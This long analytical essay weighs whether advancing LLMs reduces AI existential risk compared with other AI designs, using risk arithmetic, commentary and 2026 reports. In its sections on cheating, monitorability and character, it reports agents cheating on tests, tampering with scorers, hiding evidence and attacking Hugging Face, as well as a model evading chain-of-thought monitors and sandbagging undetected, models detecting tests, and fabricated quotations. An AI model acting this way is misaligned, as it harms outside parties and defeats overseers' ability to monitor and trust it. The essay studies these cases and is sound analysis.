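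Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested a similar restriction in case an advanced LLM, "GPT-10", develops its own goals and slips them into an agent's plans. They thought this unlikely because the LLM would not know that its outputs were driving an agent, and because it could remember a scheme only by writing it in files that people can read. Developers now train LLMs to act as agents, so a model often knows what its outputs are for. Their fallback was to keep the underlying model at about the level of GPT-4, give it better memory and tools, and have a model like GPT-4 check every plan. Developers have improved memory and tools, but they have also made the underlying models far stronger.

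The written reasons may also be misleading. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a hint in the prompt could bias an LLM's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. The philosophers tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and did not see the effect, but that was an informal check of one model. A commenter on their essay argues that a changing world may also require concepts the LLM lacks. The agent will fall behind other AIs if it has to wait for humans to invent these concepts and write about them, but its files may become harder for people to follow if it invents them itself.

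### Dependence on computing power

Training a leading LLM takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* contrasts this with a world in which the best AI depended mainly on a clever algorithm. Many more groups could compete there, and any of them could make a breakthrough at any time, so each would have to put all its staff on capabilities to avoid losing. When compute is the bottleneck, there are fewer developers, progress is easier to forecast, and a company can spare people for safety research. The post also considers LLMs less likely than hand-coded AI to improve themselves explosively. Byrnes describes the danger he expects from brain-like AGI as a "brain in a box in a basement", which governments would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

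This argument is about the race between developers, not the character of the system that wins it. The extra time lowers d_L only if developers spend it on alignment, and one commenter on the post thinks they are moving at breakneck speed and neglecting alignment. Another doubts that compute matters so much, since better software around a model can noticeably improve it at little cost. Advancing LLMs for safety's sake could also backfire, because capabilities work that makes training cheaper lets more developers in and so weakens one of the things that is supposed to make LLMs safer.

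### What the arithmetic measures

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are unusual in estimating how much language agents would reduce the risk. They begin with Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk from AI that seeks power against its designers' wishes. Carlsmith broke the risk into steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Four steps remain if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is taken as given. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged that language agents make the first and third "very substantially" less likely and the second "moderately" less likely. They then put numbers on those words in two ways. In the larger reduction, "very substantially" means a 90% cut in the probability and "moderately" means a 50% cut. In the smaller one, the cuts are 50% and 25%.

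| Step | Carlsmith | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that never seeks power is much harder to build than AI that is merely attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AI in use does seek power, with serious effects | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity loses control for good | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
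| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The larger reduction cuts the risk by a factor of 200 and the smaller one by a factor of about 5. The philosophers describe the reduction as roughly one order of magnitude, which lies between the two. The result therefore depends heavily on what "very substantially" means. Multiplying the cuts also assumes that language agents lower the risk at each step even when the previous safeguard has failed. An LLM that had learned to hide its aims could defeat several safeguards together, because it would be harder to align, more likely to seek power, and harder to catch.

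The philosophers say that their revised probabilities combine how safe language agents are with how likely people are to use them. They expected wide use because such agents would be more capable and easier to instruct, buyers would want systems they could understand, and safety itself would attract investment. Both figures are therefore closer to D, the total risk, which already includes p, and neither should be used as d_L. Using 0.05% as d_L and multiplying it by p would count the popularity of language agents twice.

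The mixture also makes the lower figure, 0.05%, hard to believe. Suppose every other kind of AGI carries Carlsmith's 10% risk, and language agents do nothing to make those other kinds safer. Even if language agents were perfectly safe, they would have to be the kind that matters in 99.5% of cases to bring the overall risk down to 0.05%. To bring it down to 1.9%, they would have to be the kind that matters in about 81% of cases. The estimates also leave out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, and they concern AGI, whereas d_L concerns superintelligence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a reason to think language agents are safer than RL agents, but we can't infer from their arithmetic whether the gap exceeds a factor of two.

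### Designs that might be safer still

Some researchers think LLMs are a poor choice and that people should build something safer. Even Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who defend language agents, accept that it may be best not to build agents at all. They argue only that language agents are the safest option if people are going to build agents anyway. One alternative is an oracle, an AI that answers questions and cannot act, but they warn that an oracle might unexpectedly develop goals as it improved.

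Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more detailed proposal called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. Bengio and his colleagues want to train the system to understand the world without teaching it to imitate or please people. They think LLMs pick up deception and self-preservation through imitation and the pursuit of human approval, whereas Byrnes credits imitation with making LLMs fairly safe. A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance were too high.

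Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, proposes "objective-driven AI", which would learn a model of the world, predict the results of different actions, and choose the actions that best satisfied its objectives. Some of those objectives would be guardrails built into the planning process. LeCun argues that this would make the system controllable by design, whereas further training of an LLM only makes bad outputs less likely. Byrnes strongly disagrees. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he cites LeCun's design as an example of AI with an unsolved alignment problem, because a planner that searches for the best way to meet its objectives will also find the loopholes in its guardrails. The danger he sees in designs like this is his main reason for preferring LLMs.

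Some designs aim for a higher standard by including proofs of safety. David Dalrymple, the British programme director mentioned earlier, has promoted one version, called "guaranteed safe AI", with Bengio and others. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will avoid those outcomes, or at least keep their probability below some limit. The proof is only as reliable as the model and the statement, and nobody knows how to write either for the world at large. A commenter on *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* makes the less ambitious suggestion that old-fashioned AI built from explicit rules would be much easier to analyse than LLMs, which are unusually opaque.

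Anyone who finds one of these designs convincing can use the same formula, but the result will favor advancing that design. Suppose the danger is 20% for LLMs, 95% for brain-like AGI and 5% for Scientist AI. If LLM capabilities work shifts five percentage points of probability from brain-like AGI to LLMs, it lowers the total risk by 3.75 points. If it shifts them from Scientist AI to LLMs, it raises the risk by 0.75 points. Shifting five points from brain-like AGI to Scientist AI would lower the risk by 4.5 points.

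On those numbers, LLM capabilities work still reduces risk unless more than about 83% of the probability it shifts to LLM-based superintelligence comes from Scientist AI. For someone who puts the risk from LLMs at 60%, that threshold is about 39%.

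## Does the advantage last as LLMs are trained to act?

The case for LLMs rests mostly on their imitating people and making plans that people can read. Both advantages could weaken, and Byrnes expects them to, as developers use more RL to make LLMs finish long tasks without help. He doubts that LLMs will ever become AGI, but thinks that if they do, it will probably be because developers have removed whatever keeps today's LLMs from being badly misaligned. RL would then determine much more of a model's behaviour and pretraining much less, and the model would keep learning indefinitely.

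### What Habryka and Christiano predicted

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a version of this worry in 2023, in the comments under Christiano's post on language model agents. Habryka expected developers to move away from the readable steps that, in Christiano's view, made such agents safe. He predicted that they would train agents in complicated game-like environments that teach long-term planning, and that they would do so end to end, adjusting the whole system according to its final results. He also expected the chain of thought to become a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, because stronger models would do more of their reasoning internally. He ranked this approach among the worst ways AI could develop if the aim was to make it easy to align.

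Christiano thought AI was moving in a much better direction, towards systems that imitate the steps of human thought and combine them. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after a chain of thought and its answers with tools would keep widening. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would change performance only marginally. He thought that even models trained this way would keep using reasoning steps that at least looked comprehensible. But he accepted that the chain of thought would become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, since a better model could answer them without it.

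They also disagreed about how much the program around the model mattered. Habryka knew of almost no task on which splitting the work between separate LLM calls did better than a good prompt. Another commenter gave the counterexample of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had removed parts of the surrounding program and found that those parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with RL.

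Habryka was right about the training, because developers have since used RL on a large scale and gained a great deal from it. Christiano's guess that end-to-end optimisation would add little looks wrong, but he was right that written reasoning and tools would become central. His prediction about comprehensible steps was also fairly accurate. Investigators of a serious incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 could still read the agents' reasons in the chain of thought.

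Whether reasoning has moved inside the network is harder to judge. A later commenter called that prediction "largely falsified", because transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, were unreliable at combining even two facts without writing out their reasoning. The reply was that a model can usually answer a difficult question correctly without visible reasoning, so it needs the chain of thought only for problems near the limit of its ability. If both are correct, a model probably has to write down its reasoning to carry out a complicated scheme, but it may not have to for a simple act of sabotage, which monitoring the chain of thought could therefore miss.

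### Cheating

RL rewards results, and sometimes a model can get the rewarded result without doing the task. In 2025 Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat this way can become misaligned in other respects too. The same training produced less misalignment when Anthropic told the model that the cheating was acceptable. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions comes to see itself as a bad character and then behaves like one elsewhere. If so, the harm depends partly on how the model interprets its own behaviour, and developers have some control over that.

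Models now cheat on tests often enough to make measurements of their ability unreliable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

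| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not reflect the model's character alone. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

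A month later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of the agents joined. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the findings that agents tried to tamper with the scoring and hide evidence of their cheating.

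According to Greenblatt, the reason agents most often gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted the solutions to particular tasks or access to shared infrastructure. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and at least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

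The incident fits Byrnes's worry about systems that search for whatever achieves an objective, since the agents harmed an outside company for the sake of a test score. It is little evidence that they wanted power for its own sake. It also doesn't establish that RL was the cause, since people cheat on tests too and the models could have learned to cheat from the many accounts of it they had read. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations, and The Decoder lists whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs as an open question. Until someone answers it, the incident is good evidence that an LLM-based system can behave this way, but weak evidence about how much worse additional RL would make things.

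### Can people still read the reasoning?

The investigators could discuss motives only because they had the agents' chains of thought, and that source of evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected.

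The news site Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its own chain of thought. It also reports that a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of the cases it was meant to catch with Sol, but fewer than 11% with Astra when Astra was instructed to evade it. OpenAI's technical documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to Gizmodo, which also reports that just telling Astra about a monitor could change how much reasoning it wrote.

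Researchers at OpenAI are worried too. Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought is a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment and "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

The worst figures may be less worrying than they look. OpenAI obtained most of them by telling the model to evade monitoring, and a model's ability to hide something when told to is not evidence that it wants to. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the earlier point about complicated schemes.

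Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence why monitorability fell. Forkast attributes it to "recurrent depth", a design in which the network passes its internal results through the same layers several times before producing the next token. This would let the model do more reasoning without writing it down. But Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who has explained the technique in detail, treats its use in Astra as a rumour and questions whether it has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

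If the rumour is correct, Habryka's prediction about internal reasoning is coming true partly through a change of architecture. A LessWrong commenter warned in late 2025 that developers would eventually turn to recurrent designs, and that much of the evidence for LLM safety would then stop applying because it came from readable chains of thought. The researcher he was answering replied that recurrent networks need not be harder to understand, and that he had studied them and found them easier to interpret than LLMs. A recurrent system would still count as LLM-based, since only its architecture would have changed.

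### Are the models better behaved?

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, a model faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time when run without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%.

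The 0% result is more convincing than the fall in flags because it concerns what the model did, which is easier to check than what it was thinking. Flags could also fall partly because the model became harder to catch. But OpenAI designed the test after a well-known failure, so the 0% result may not extend to temptations nobody has thought of.

METR had described this problem in June, before Astra's release. It was somewhat reassured by Sol's open misbehaviour, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch Sol cheating and concealing things, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, since a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may just learn not to write them down. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because they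 might have learned to avoid detection. Astra shows fewer problems than Sol and is harder to monitor. It may show fewer problems because it is better aligned or because it is better at concealing them. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't settle this question, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so.

Anthropic's findings are less worrying. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model whose alignment risk Anthropic rated very low. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model.

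A rating like this depends on both how the model tends to behave and how much damage it could do, so a model may rate well mainly because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR thinks models' limited capabilities currently do more to limit the danger than their dispositions do. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the risk is slowly rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment methods. The absence of a disaster so far does little to change that estimate.

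Test results are also less informative when the model can detect that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, discusses Anthropic's analysis of that model, which found that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being evaluated, some forms of misbehaviour became modestly more common. The small increase is mildly reassuring about that model, but thezvi expects later ones to get better at noticing tests and to mention it less.

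### Alignment by default

In late 2025 an alignment researcher argued on LessWrong that LLM alignment was essentially on track. Theorists had long warned that RL on imperfect goals would produce systems that cared about the wrong things, but he said models had kept getting better at doing what people intended as developers applied more RL. He thought cheating was rarer than the theories implied, and that models usually admitted to it when asked. He also thought they were not clever enough to hide a plot in their chains of thought, and said nobody had seen one plotting to take over the world.

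Some of his evidence came from experiments in which a model faced pressure to lie. In a simulated trading firm, a model made an illegal trade after its colleagues hinted that they wanted it to. But the rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when instructions clearly discouraged the trade and rose to nearly 100% when they clearly encouraged it, which suggests that the model was trying to work out what its managers wanted. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

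Critics had a different experience of the same models. One said that models lied to him every day. In his example, a chatbot that could not read a scanned document invented quotations from it, then invented more when he insisted on real ones. Others called this ordinary error, since a system that makes up the contents of a document will make up something plausible. He replied that the inventions always looked like exactly what he had asked for, as one would expect if training had rewarded the appearance of success. Another critic cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt asked it to say that the task was impossible.

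The events of 2026 support the critics' view of cheating. Agents sometimes tried to hide it, and the most persistent models cheated more inventively than the optimistic account would suggest. Yet the investigators found little intent to deceive people, so the claim that LLMs aren't plotting against humanity has held up better than the claim that they are honest. The next question is whether good behaviour at this level of ability would continue in a superintelligence.

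### Does a trained character survive?

According to one theory of LLM training, which Anthropic calls the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them. This would explain why a few examples of helpfulness can make a model helpful in many settings. It would also explain odd results, such as when a model began answering questions in Victorian prose after training on archaic bird names.

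Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the theory for the sake of argument and still expects it to fail. Suppose a robot running Claude wants to make coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character doesn't think of kicking the baby aside, or rejects the idea when it considers the result. But a superintelligence would face choices involving concepts that no human has ever had, and its pretraining data would contain no example of a kind superintelligence making them, so it would have to extrapolate. Bostock thinks a character that became superintelligent through RL would end up with different values from those people would reach by growing wiser in ways they endorsed. He compares RL to growing up on endless programming and mathematics problems, with heroin and electric shocks as the feedback.

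One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also lack a kind superintelligence to copy, so the comparison depends on how they enhanced it. Another expected the motives strengthened earlier in training to mostly persist, with no sudden break, because a model would not reach some threshold and then start basing its behavior on how a superintelligence would act. This commenter worried about a model that behaved well without ever having a good character, and that would stop pretending once it had enough power.

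An Anthropic researcher who disagreed with the optimistic essay also argued that some long tasks directly reward gaining resources, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. A model has to do those things to score well, so the gentler characters also available from pretraining don't help much. Still, this researcher thinks current models are quite well aligned and puts the chance of catastrophe from each of several such routes at less than 50%. The optimist answered that RL would have to select very strongly to overcome everything the model had learned about goodness from human text, and that developers can correct bad characters before the model becomes very capable.

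Bostock's argument is about matching human values in full, which may be more than survival requires. Whether a superintelligence with somewhat different values would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's future would be lost. The argument also doesn't suggest that non-LLM systems are safer, since they would not start from a human character. If it is right, d_L should be higher than the behaviour of today's chatbots suggests, though not necessarily as high as d_N.

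### Two kinds of LLM-based superintelligence

In 2023 Habryka suggested that Christiano clarify that he favoured a particular way of building language model agents, not such agents in general, and Christiano revised his post to make this clearer. The distinction also matters for the probability calculation, because "LLM-based" covers both agents made of readable steps and agents whose behaviour comes mainly from RL on results.

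Suppose the danger is 20% for a readable LLM-based superintelligence, 70% for an RL-heavy one and 95% for a non-LLM one. Suppose also that capabilities work makes the RL-heavy kind ten percentage points more likely to come first, and each of the other two five points less likely.

| Kind of superintelligence | Danger | Chance of coming first, before | Chance of coming first, after |
|---|---|---|---|
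| Readable LLM | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| RL-heavy LLM | 70% | 25% | 35% |
| Non-LLM | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| Total risk | | 70% | 71.25% |

The first superintelligence is now more likely to be LLM-based (p has risen from 50% to 55%), but the total risk has risen by 1.25 percentage points. Displacing the non-LLM system lowers the risk by 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 points, and displacing the readable LLM raises it by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. The starting probabilities don't affect this result. Someone who used only two categories would have started with a d_L of 45%, the average of the two LLM-based kinds, and predicted that the risk would fall by 2.5 points. That prediction would be wrong because it holds d_L fixed, when the work itself raised d_L to about 52%.

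Given these dangers, making RL-heavy LLMs more likely increases the total risk if more than a third of their added probability comes from readable LLMs. Shifting five percentage points of probability from RL-heavy LLMs to readable ones lowers the total risk by 2.5 points without changing p.

Real systems will be harder to classify. Christiano distinguished RL on results from process-based RL, in which an overseer rewards actions that look sensible in advance, regardless of their results. He thought process-based RL was about as safe as imitation and more likely to be competitive. One commenter worried that an agent trained to get its proposals approved might still learn to exploit its overseer's mistakes. If Christiano is right, though, a model could be trained with a lot of process-based RL and still belong closer to 20% than to 70%.

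Even an RL-heavy LLM superintelligence may be less dangerous than a non-LLM one. A commenter on Byrnes's work agrees that adding RL and continual learning to LLMs will bring back the dangers he describes. But the commenter argues that developers would add these ingredients gradually, so they could study systems with most of the dangerous features before building one with all of them. The last step would still be frightening, because earlier methods might fail just when the system became powerful enough for failure to matter. The commenter tentatively prefers this gradual path to building superintelligence from scratch.

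The evidence from 2025 and 2026 cannot confirm that preference. It all comes from LLM-based systems, and no non-LLM system of comparable general ability exists, so nobody has measured the gap between d_L and d_N. Evidence that RL makes LLMs cheat could raise the estimates of both, since a non-LLM system might get far more of its behaviour from RL.

This uncertainty affects the ranking of options. Someone who expects every LLM-based superintelligence to be RL-heavy, and who puts the danger at 70% for LLM-based superintelligence and 95% for other kinds, should still think LLMs are the safer route. But 95% is much less than twice 70%, so this person should rank LLM safety work above capabilities work.

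## Could another kind of AI arrive first, and would faster LLM progress prevent it?

However safe LLMs are, advancing them changes which superintelligence comes first only if another kind of AI might otherwise arrive first and faster LLM progress makes that less likely. Faster progress could easily help the other kind of AI instead. Most people who expect another kind to arrive first think LLMs have a weakness that more training will not fix.

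### What LLMs may never learn to do

In the 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who thinks LLMs will stop improving before they are powerful enough to transform the world. In June 2026 he added that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He gave the example of chess engines, which keep improving but will never take over the world, even though Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17. He thinks LLMs may keep getting better at some things while staying bad at others, some of which superintelligence needs. Rising test scores are therefore evidence against his view only if the tests measure the abilities he thinks LLMs lack.

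Byrnes thinks LLMs lack the ability to keep building new knowledge on top of new knowledge. An LLM stores most of its knowledge in its parameters, which normally stay fixed after training. Whatever it works out later has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Byrnes accepts that an LLM might invent a new mathematical concept if existing work had come close to it. He doubts that it could then spend months exploring the concept and building a whole field on it, with the entire field held in the context window. People also do this kind of learning in ordinary life. Someone who packs groceries every day develops a feel for what goes where, and this learning changes the person as well as any notes they keep.

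A possible remedy is to train the model on its own discoveries. One commenter imagined a million copies of a future Claude model each gathering a week of experience, which Anthropic would then use to train the next version, much as each human generation teaches the next. Byrnes thinks this might work a little, but he expects the model to get worse in the long run because it would also learn its own mistakes, become confident in them and make more. The commenter replied that the agents could run experiments and consult human reviewers before anything went into the training data. That is reasonable, but how well it answers Byrnes's objection depends on how much checking the process would need.

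Byrnes's case is hard for outsiders to assess because he withheld part of it. He wrote in 2023 that his detailed reasons, if right, might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. He has admitted that LLMs have become more capable than he would have guessed. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says that LLMs will not become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever", but adds that he could be wrong and that other people should plan for that possibility.

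Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after publicly calling LLMs a "dead end" for truly intelligent systems, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). He made the same case at the RAISE conference the following July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, is building the "world models" that his objective-driven AI would use to plan. LeCun would presumably give a very low p, but that gives him no reason to advance LLMs for safety's sake. An article by Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

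### How soon a successor could come

If LLMs could eventually reach superintelligence, another kind of AI would have to get there sooner to be first. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that a new approach could come quite soon. He is arguing against people who say that LLMs are a dead end and conclude that nobody needs to worry about AI for decades.

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. One common version puts the chance of no successor within t years at a/(a + t), where a is the number of years since the last breakthrough. The transformer dates from 2017, so a is 9, which gives a 50% chance of something equally revolutionary within nine years and a 25% chance within three (1 − 9/12). Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a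 breakthrough on that scale within a little over five years. These results match the figures in his essay. He thinks the wait could be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AIs will increasingly help them.

The formula uses only dates, so it gives the same answer for any two fields with the same dates, whatever people in them are working on. It also estimates the chance of a breakthrough as important as the transformer, which might turn out to be an improvement to LLMs or might lead nowhere near superintelligence. The 25% is therefore a reason not to assume that an alternative must be far away, but it is not an estimate of 1 − p.

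Alexander, though, does not expect much of a race between LLMs and another kind of AI. He thinks the leading companies won't risk a new approach while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stalled, he expects the companies would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, then scale whichever one worked, so the new approach would replace LLMs after they had stalled.

Byrnes expects a much more abrupt transition. He thinks that once brain-like AGI did anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take perhaps 0–30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Training it might take no more computing power than one consumer gaming chip provides. Brain-like AGI could therefore overtake LLMs while they were still improving, and the big companies might not notice it coming. Byrnes guesses that AGI will arrive in 5–25 years.

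A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that people expect superintelligence soon only because LLMs have succeeded, so anyone who thinks LLMs will fizzle should expect a long wait. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. That is a good objection to a short timeline, but it doesn't raise p. If LLMs can't become superintelligent, the first superintelligence will be something else, whether it comes in 2032 or 2090.

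Greenblatt is one of the few people to have put numbers on this question. Replying to Byrnes in 2025, he gave about a 65% chance that LLMs are the main route to AGI, or to the full automation of AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035. He could not imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He was more confused about superintelligence, but guessed there was about a 30% chance that people would build it basically by scaling LLMs. The 30% is not a direct estimate of p, because an LLM with a good deal added to it would still count as LLM-based here.

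The drop from 65% to 30% still matters because LLMs could reach AGI first and then design a superintelligence that works differently. Anyone who wants to raise p has to consider that last step too, since success at the earlier ones does not guarantee it.

### What recent results can show

LLMs have often overcome limits that were supposed to be permanent. People used to say that LLMs could think only in a single pass, but now they write out long chains of reasoning and revise them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give this example on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* They say it isn't clear. They write about LLMs because LLMs are what currently works, and they warn that another approach might reach superintelligence soon even if LLMs don't.

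A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to explore to find out the rules and goals. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test was released in March 2026, the best score from a leading model was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is the fair comparison with the March score. On a second setup, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9%.

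A claim made in March that LLMs could not find their way around an unfamiliar environment would have been refuted within six months. Byrnes's claim is harder to test, because these puzzles are short and what the player learns from one can fit in a context window or a page of notes. Success shows that an LLM can learn and use a few new rules, but not that it could do this for years, with each discovery building on thousands of earlier ones. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that managing context was a weakness on these puzzles, and that better software around the model was enough to fix it there.

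Byrnes also warns against generalising from the tasks LLMs do best. He says AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice environments, and much of the effort goes into programming. LLMs' good results in programming may reflect that effort.

A lasting failure would be more informative. One participant in the discussion with Greenblatt suggested watching whether LLMs have fully automated AI research by 2030–2032. This person expects that by then the growth in computing power must slow and easily available training text will have run out, so continued failure would strongly suggest that progress needs a new approach. For now, results like Astra's are a reason to raise p somewhat, especially for people who doubted LLMs because of what they could not do last year.

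### The money behind the alternatives

Investors are putting large sums into alternatives to LLMs. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Observer calls it Europe's largest seed round (a new company's first major investment). World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had raised $1 billion a month earlier, and General Intuition had raised $134 million in October 2025. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, has left to start a company based on reinforcement learning.

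The three funding rounds total nearly $2.2 billion, which is a lot for companies with little to sell. But Byrnes's figure of billions a year suggests that LLM developers spend a similar amount on specialised data alone. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says that the company is starting with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months like an ordinary startup. Its technology will probably be used first in factories and hospitals.

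The funding totals are also a poor measure of how close a rival is. LeBrun himself predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. Byrnes is most worried about brain-like AGI, and he thinks progress toward it comes from researchers who play with toy models and publish their papers and code online. If he is right, the important work may not need a billion dollars and could be happening in a university department that investors don't know about.

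### How LLMs could hold rivals back

The argument relies on the hope that a strong LLM industry leaves fewer resources for other kinds of AI. Byrnes partly agrees. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that a new kind of AI will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things that LLMs can't, and LLMs can already do a lot. Each improvement in LLMs makes this harder. A talented student who might have worked on another learning algorithm can earn far more by improving an LLM, and a company with limited chips will use them for the product that sells.

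LLMs have overtaken another kind of AI before. DeepMind's MuZero and similar RL agents were among the most impressive AI systems of the late 2010s. According to Greenblatt, they were not much use for the tasks people cared about, and LLMs dramatically outcompeted them. Byrnes now describes RL as a "forgotten backwater" of AI, although LLM developers use RL as a stage of training.

Lock-in could make the advantage last. Programmers build on the code they have, and one LessWrong commenter argues that a working and probably safe AI system would set a path that others would follow. The commenter compares this to Linus Torvalds's decision to keep the programming language C++ out of the Linux kernel, which lasted for decades. The equivalent for AI would be chips, software libraries and staff that all suit LLMs, so another method would have to be much better to be worth switching to.

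Lock-in would restrain a large company much more than a small group starting from scratch, and so would a shortage of chips or training data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes says that the AI he expects would not rely on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute, which would also let its developers run experiments much faster than LLM developers can. If he is right, buying up chips would not stop such a project. LLMs would hold it back mainly by drawing away the talent and attention of the few people who could come up with the needed ideas.

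### How LLMs could speed rivals up

LLMs also help people do research, including research on whatever might replace LLMs, and their contribution inside AI companies has grown quickly. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this share, which is a reason for caution.

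OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

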